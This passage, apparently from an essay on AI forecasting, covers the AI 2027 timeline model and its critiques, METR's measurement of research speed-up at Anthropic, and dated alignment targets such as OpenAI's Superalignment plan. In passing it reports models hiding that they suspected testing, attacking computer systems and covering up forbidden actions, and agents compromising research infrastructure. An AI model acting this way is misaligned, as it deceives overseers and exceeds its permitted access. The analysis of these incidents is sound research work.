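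Jurkovic's final estimate was shorter than the reasoning behind it implied. The reasoning started with a gap of 12 to 24 months, about half of which AI would already have crossed. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months.

### The median case by hand

Lifland's 80% range for saturating RE-Bench ran from September 2025 to January 2031, or 5 to 69 months after the forecast. If the distribution is lognormal, its median is the geometric mean of these limits, about 18.6 months, or October 2026. Adding 42.5 months would put the superhuman coder in spring 2030.

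But the model also assumes that AI speeds up the research as it crosses the gaps. Half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI accelerates only the algorithms. If x is the share of the total gap that AI has already crossed, then

pace of algorithms = 1.17 × (8.5 / 1.17)^x

overall pace = (1 + pace of algorithms) / 2

The 1.17 is the middle of the forecasters' 5–60% range for the speed-up at saturation, and the 8.5 is Lifland's median for the speed-up from a superhuman coder. The table divides the 42.5 months into four equal periods of 10.6 months.

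| Part of the gap | Overall pace at the start (2024 = 1) | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Third quarter | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Last quarter | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The total is 21.7 months, about half of 42.5. The model then subtracts 1.2 months because companies have their best systems before the public does. This puts the arrival of the superhuman coder around July 2028, five months before the full simulation's median of December 2028. A difference like this is unsurprising, because the medians of skewed times add up exactly to the median of their total only if the times are perfectly correlated.

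The result is fairly sensitive to the final speed-up. It rises from 21.7 months to 31 at the low end of Lifland's 80% range for the speed-up (2.5) and falls to 14 at the high end (40). Nobody had ever built a superhuman coder, so there was no record from which to estimate the speed-up.

### Shared errors and unknown gaps

The seven estimates aren't independent. The first comes directly from METR's time horizon trend, and the second uses the same trend to estimate how quickly AI learns to handle more code. If METR's trend is misleading, both are wrong in the same direction. The difficulties may also be related, since an AI that is bad at planning would struggle with long tasks, vague instructions and parallel projects.

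Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by making the simulated gaps positively correlated. All seven gaps would exceed their medians less than 1% of the time if they were independent, but half the time if they were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, the 80% range for Lifland's total would run from 6 to 295 months at the 2024 pace. Correlation widens the range, but it can't correct medians that are all too short or all too long.

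The forecasters' disagreement shows how little the evidence constrained them. FutureSearch's medians for feedback loops and specialisation are each six times Jurkovic's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* accepts the date for saturating RE-Bench but argues that a system that saturates it might still be very far from a superhuman coder that a company could use.

The "other" gap is meant to cover whatever the forecasters forgot. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. The reply there partly concedes this, since people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but adds that most earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding.

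In the oldest survey of software projects, the median cost overrun was 34%. An overrun of a third on Lifland's 37 months of named gaps would add about a year, twice the allowance for unknown gaps. However, Lifland also added a margin outside the model, which moved the overall median from December 2028 to 2030.

A margin for unknown gaps can only make the forecast later, but a forecast based on the list may already be too late, because AI might not have to cross every gap before it speeds up research a lot. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt says he concluded that AI was more useful at a lower level of ability than expected.

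Greenblatt also underestimated the gap between METR's tasks and software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check. Greenblatt expected agents' 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on the easily checked tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. If horizons double every four months, a fourfold difference is worth 8 months of progress and a twentyfold difference about 17. The error of about 9 months is larger than most of the gaps in Lifland's list.

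### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the forecast came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code as well as the text and concluded that the model's structure had little justification.

One objection concerns the growth of time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

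4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require another 36 doublings but add only 8 months. With a constant doubling time, those 36 doublings would add over 13 years. The curve is a poor way to use measurements of what AI can do today because its forecast hardly depends on them.

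titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI was progressing about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

For the RE-Bench part of the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026, but the simulation instead used ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that the maximum was below the target of 1.5 and that AI had nearly reached it already.

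The gap estimates are hard to criticise in this way, because nobody can check the size of a gap that AI hasn't crossed. titotal considered this the main problem with the estimates. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's time horizons, to show how little can be concluded from the data. The curves had superhuman coders arriving anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent their model, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to build something better. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but later wrote that it plausibly would.

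By then Lifland had revised the model in response to other feedback, moving the gap method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which accounted for about eight months of the delay, made research harder to speed up as the easy discoveries run out. The revised models still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

The objection about missing validation was correct, but it doesn't show whether the forecast was too early or too late. Time horizons have since followed the model fairly closely. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, a run selected to match the scenario's speed. This supports the model only to a limited degree, because the comparison covers less than a year and only one of the model's inputs.

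### From gaps to a larger model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the gap method with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how computing power, staff and AI labour together produce progress. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. The milestone also changed to the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

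A forecasting model with more parameters isn't necessarily more accurate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its forecast doesn't require AI to automate all coding or develop superhuman research judgement, but its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Choosing between the two models is largely a matter of judgement because there are so few past cases to test either on.

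AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new task suite and new models had shown faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

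By August the group no longer wanted to rely so heavily on time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods. The favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months = D × log₂((target − 1) / (current − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time D of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

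This method avoids relying on a poorly known target, but it depends on a starting point that is also poorly known. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound. The method gives 13 months with a starting uplift of 4 and 44 months with 1.04. Self-reports are weak evidence for choosing between them, because the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

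The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue to a guessed level for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be.

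The authors also adjusted the results for things the model left out. Lifland moved the date later to account for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set a six-month minimum for the later stage, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel. Retraining AI with new algorithms is a good example of such a step, and until shortly before, the model had left out the time it takes.

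### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to compare them with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July after getting more data, and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

A pace of 65% corresponds to an overrun ratio of 1.5, and 75% to 1.3, about the same as the average overrun in software projects. The similarity may be a coincidence. AI 2027 described one plausible scenario, which was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so events could move more slowly than the scenario and still match what its authors expected.

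The average also combines very different results. The scenario had AI going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The uplift from AI was well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting value. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February rather than 65%.

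The August update calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. A constant pace was a reasonable assumption only while AI's contribution to its own development stayed near the predicted path.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the first detailed outside measurement of that contribution. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

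The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

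METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

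Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

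### A result that the model had almost ruled out

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement gives about the same number. The group's own model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the group's.

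Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

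Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's benefit per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
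| Keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the least convincing. It keeps only the small share of simulations that happened to match the new estimate and uses their later predictions, but a surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought an acceleration this large had a 30% chance of happening if it wasn't. Since the model gave the acceleration only a 4% chance, they should now be only about 55% sure that the model is sound. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They haven't settled why the model was wrong.

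The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. Applying the same 80% to the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give an acceleration of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. The methods in the table also share several inputs, as the August methods did, so their agreement on a date within about 18 months comes partly from counting the same evidence several times.

### How far the dates have moved

The table shows the group's median dates at each revision. The first two rows are results of the gap model, and the rest are the authors' own forecasts.

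| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2030 | – |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In less than a year, Lifland's date moved more than four years earlier, even though the new milestone is harder to reach. A method whose median can move by years in either direction within months can't support a plan that depends on a particular year, although forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives.

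In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the gap model ran from December 2025 to after 2050. That range reflected the uncertainty better than any of the medians did, and every later median falls inside it. The narrower prediction, about how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026, failed.

Most of the large revisions came from changes to the estimated speed-up from AI rather than to the lengths of the gaps. Expecting a smaller speed-up was a major reason for moving the date three to five years later in December 2025, and finding a larger one was the main reason for moving it earlier in November 2026. The forecast therefore differs greatly from a software plan, where finishing one task rarely makes all the others several times faster.

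Lifland's margin for unknown problems shows how hard it is to know which correction to apply. The margin moved Lifland's 2025 forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and in August 2026 Lifland was glad of the change because 2030 then looked more accurate. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the unadjusted date of December 2028 will probably prove closer, though still too late.

### The case for bottlenecks

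People who expect slower progress argue that faster coding leaves other blockers in place, such as limited computing power for experiments. METR's result supports part of their argument. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress.

AI's capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute, so doubling the pace of progress through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up in labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report about twelve.

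Cotra's estimate therefore already includes a large loss from limited computing power and from ideas getting harder to find. What matters for the forecast is whether those losses grow. Suppose that computing power for experiments stays on its old path, and compare two invented rules for how fast algorithms improve when AI multiplies research labour by L:

- *Substitutes*: pace = √L, so extra labour always helps.
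- *Bottleneck*: pace = 1 / (0.7/L + 0.3), so the pace can never exceed 3.3, however much labour there is.

When L is 10, the first rule gives 3.2 and the second 2.7, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell them apart. When L is 100, the first gives 10 and the second 3.3. A forecaster who chooses the first rule will expect explosive progress, while one who chooses the second will expect the acceleration to level off soon. titotal made a similar point in 2025 with curves that fitted the same past data but predicted very different futures.

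Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early limit, because METR saw internal data that outsiders haven't seen. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and a bottleneck may not be visible until it slows research.

Another reason for doubt is that tests differ from real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

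Greenblatt puts the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks at a factor of only two or three, and doesn't think it is growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, a factor of three takes about 6 months to close and a factor of 33 takes about 20. Disagreement over this gap could move the predicted date by more than a year. But short horizons on internal tasks don't rule out a large speed-up, since researchers can still give AI the many smaller pieces of a project.

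Research judgement may be harder to automate than coding. The original gap model left out research judgement because a superhuman coder didn't have to choose experiments, but a Superhuman AI Researcher does. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an outside group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, however, researchers judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful.

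## Alignment and automation targets with dates attached

AI companies and safety researchers sometimes announce a date by which they want to clear a technical blocker in their own work. These targets are closer to open research than most software projects are, because nobody knows how to solve the problem when the group picks the date. They are also much harder to score, because a group may aim for a date it doesn't expect to meet, and few groups explain how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded.

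A missed target gives an overrun ratio if the group later solves the problem, but only a censored case if the group abandons the work. If the group redefines its goal halfway, the estimate and the actual time refer to different tasks. The problem can also change during the work, for instance because new AI models behave differently, and the original solution may then no longer be worth finding.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

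OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Aligning superintelligence means making sure that AI much smarter than people follows human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led a new team for this work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

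The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with vast amounts of computing power to solve the rest of the alignment problem. AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to evaluate alone, and the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

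OpenAI said in a footnote that a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Few groups offer a test even this specific, but it couldn't settle a close case because OpenAI didn't say how many researchers had to agree. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and gave no probability of meeting it.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, which cites CNBC for the news, quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. We can't tell whether four years was a reasonable estimate, because the plan assumed resources the team apparently never had.

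The problem is still open. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). By December 2026, 41 of the 48 months had passed, so the overrun ratio is at least 0.85. Someone could still finish on time, though that looks unlikely.

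Researchers have made more progress on the automated alignment researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of a model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and tested it in training runs of about 30 minutes. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

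These ten failures all have public benchmarks, so an agent can see whether a fix worked. The Superalignment team also needed help with problems whose answers people can't easily check, and Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly to avoid that difficulty. Still, this part of the plan moved forward after the team that proposed it no longer existed. A field can make progress on a target even when the project that set it fails, which fits the earlier explanation for why fields can be early while their projects are late.

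### A goal and a forecast in the same essay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei set a goal and made a forecast for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said the company was "doubling down" on this work, but promised no particular amount of money, staff or computing power. The long-term aim was something like an MRI scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5–10 years.

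The goal was 20 months away if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and 32 months away if it means the end. Suppose the MRI arrives five to ten years after the essay and is also what the goal required. Treating the goal as an estimate would then give an overrun ratio between 1.9 and 6, even though Amodei's forecast had been right. The descriptions of the goal and the MRI differ a little, and a tool could detect most problems in today's models before it worked on very advanced ones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

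The date seems to be based on when Anthropic would need the tools. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and was very concerned about deploying it without a better grasp of how it works. A deadline chosen this way reflects the expected pace of AI and gives almost no information about how long interpretability will take. The forecast is the 5–10 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses that figure, although it attributes it to AI companies in general.

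Scoring the goal requires deciding what "reliably", "most" and "model problems" mean. "Most" is especially hard to judge because it requires knowing how many problems a model has. One could indirectly estimate the share that interpretability tools detect. If ordinary tests of behaviour had found 50 problems, and interpretability tools used separately found 20 of them, the tools' estimated detection rate would be 40%. But the rate might be very different for problems that don't show up in behaviour, which are the ones where interpretability matters most.

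Researchers can solve the counting difficulty by planting the problems themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. A series of such exercises would give a real success rate, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Anthropic has made progress towards the goal since then. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) notes that all recent system cards (the reports published with new models) include evidence from interpretability. This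 shows that the tools are useful, but not that they find most problems. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, prompted by Amodei's essay, doubts that interpretability can provide high reliability, though its author once believed it could.

On 3 December 2026, four weeks before the earlier reading of the deadline, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had changed. The team had mainly aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

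This is partly because the problem changed. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers have to find out why. The new priorities may suit the 2027 goal better than the old ones did, since a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. But if Anthropic announces in 2027 that it has met the goal, the work behind the announcement will differ from what the essay led readers to expect.

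### Two groups that reviewed their own plans

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular problems that stand in the way of safe AI, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams had now given up full understanding as their main aim, which is some evidence that the original problem was harder, or less useful to solve, than they had thought. It doesn't show how much longer a solution would have taken.

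An older example is the set of new research directions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, announced in 2018. MIRI kept most of the results private. In a December 2020 strategy update, its leaders reported that this work had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI hadn't published a deadline, so there is no estimate to compare with the time it spent. The admission is still valuable because groups rarely announce that a research programme has failed, and without such announcements outsiders can't tell whether work is slow or has been abandoned.

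### The automated research intern

OpenAI's next dated targets were for automating research. In an October 2025 livestream quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. These objectives were the "core thrust" of the company's research programme, though that is not a promise of specific resources.

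Altman's "plausible" is too weak to test, because it could describe a 20% chance or an 80% chance. His statement would have been reasonable whether or not the intern was ready on time.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, a research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices.

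Outsiders mostly questioned the grading. Gear Live (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to the company's own metrics. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the 3.1 days measure how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

OpenAI did publish more direct evidence. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier on tasks with a known outcome. But among the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, over half needed someone to step in at least once. The definition of the intern allows for human direction, so this doesn't disqualify it, but tasks of a few days are several times longer and probably need more help.

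The definition also leaves out the success rate. If "a few days" means 24 working hours and METR's curve has a β of 1, an agent that completes half of such tasks has a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, while one that completes 80% of them has a 50% horizon of 96 hours. The higher success rate therefore requires two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Altman announced the target only eleven months before it was due, so the choice of success rate could decide whether OpenAI was on time or more than half a year late.

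OpenAI's claim is believable for tasks with a clear test of success, because METR found in November that the best public models could finish tasks about a working week long. So it's reasonable to count the intern as on time, with an overrun ratio of about 1, if one accepts OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. This target is even harder to score, since a system that contributes one useful idea a year would arguably meet it. As of August 2026, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents, and people chose the research priorities. Some outside forecasters nevertheless expect a more demanding milestone to be reached in 2027.

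OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It has promised to slow or stop development again if it can't make a system safe enough. Such a delay shouldn't count as a forecasting error, because it would be a decision about risk.

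### Predicted and actual dates at Anthropic

Hardly any alignment group publishes both when it expected to finish a project and when it did. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest. The company published its first goals with target dates in February 2026 and keeps an archive of old versions of the roadmap. The last column below shows the number of days from setting the goal to completing it, divided by the number of days originally planned.

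| Goal | Set | Original target | Outcome | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | Done 29 March | 0.93 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Done by 2 April | 1.02 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | Done by 8 July | 1.05 |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside testers do | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Done 6 October | 0.72 |
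| List what extreme security would require | 2 April | 15 May | Broadly done 30 September | 4.2 |
| Build a prototype that verifies a model's outputs | 2 April | 30 September | Done 30 September | 1.0 |
| Check more systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Retired 19 October, partly done | – |

The median of the six ratios is 1.0, but the mean is 1.5 because of one long delay. Ten days before the security list was due, Anthropic postponed it so that staff could work on a more urgent security goal. The work was exactly on time when measured from the revised plan of 5 May. Such records should therefore include the first date as well as the latest one.

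Most of these goals were reports or first steps, which a team can finish on time by doing less. Finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) was a research problem, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet that goal. It decided in advance that its own method had to match or exceed what all the participants in its bug bounty programme could find together. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, and the company finished 87 days early. The comparisons covered safeguards against biological weapons, but the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

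The goal about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, had no such test. Anthropic did some of the work but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It has since retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. The result is hard to count as either a success or a failure, because dropping the checks was sensible but Anthropic left other work unfinished.

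Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that public dates help its departments coordinate. The dates are therefore meant to influence the work, like software estimates that developers try to meet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic treats them as public goals rather than commitments. Several larger goals are still open, including a broad security upgrade due in July 2027, so the finished ones may give too favourable a picture of how well Anthropic meets its dates.

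Transluce, a research group that develops tools for overseeing AI, may produce a similar record. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes the group's plan to train an AI that answers questions about other models' behaviour. The plan has stages meant to show whether the work is on track, and Transluce has promised regular updates.

### How much so few targets can show

Of the dated targets that OpenAI and Amodei announced, only the one for a research intern has clearly come due. A company that meets one target out of one could still have a true success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even ten successes out of ten would only rule out rates below about 74%, and only if the targets were independent and had clear tests. Anthropic's seven goals don't meet those conditions, because one company set them, worked on them and graded them within eight months.

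The sample is also far from random, because companies choose which targets to announce and can drop private ones unnoticed. We can't use these cases to calculate a typical overrun for alignment research or to conclude that companies predict capability research better than safety research.

These cases suggest that a long research plan may not last until its deadline. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team 10 months into a 48-month plan, and Anthropic's interpretability team changed its main aim within 20 months of Amodei's essay. MIRI gave up its main research programme about two years after announcing it. An estimate of the time needed to clear a blocker that assumes steady work leaves out the chance that the group will lose its staff or computing power, or decide to work on something else.

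## Methods that correct estimates of research time

A planner can allow for staff losses and changes of direction by starting from the record of similar projects, which had them too. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on construction and software projects. A planner can correct bias fairly easily by multiplying every estimate by the same number, but scatter is much harder to reduce, and often planners can only widen their ranges to allow for it.

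### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. A planner collects comparable past projects, works out how far each one overran, and decides what risk of an overrun to accept. The planner then increases the new estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, large enough that no more than that proportion of the past projects would still have overrun.

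The invented team with five blockers could use its own record, in which the overrun ratios were 0.5, 0.8, 1.3, 2.4 and at least 3. For a new blocker estimated at 10 days, the team should plan for 13 days for an even chance of finishing on time, and 24 days for a four in five chance. It can't give a date for a nine in ten chance, because it stopped keeping records before the fifth blocker was cleared.

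Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of the method in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The British Treasury has required it for large projects since 2003. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) tested whether this worked by comparing later British transport projects with an earlier Treasury review and with American projects that didn't use the method.

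| Projects | Number | Average cost overrun | Intended share within budget | Actual share within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
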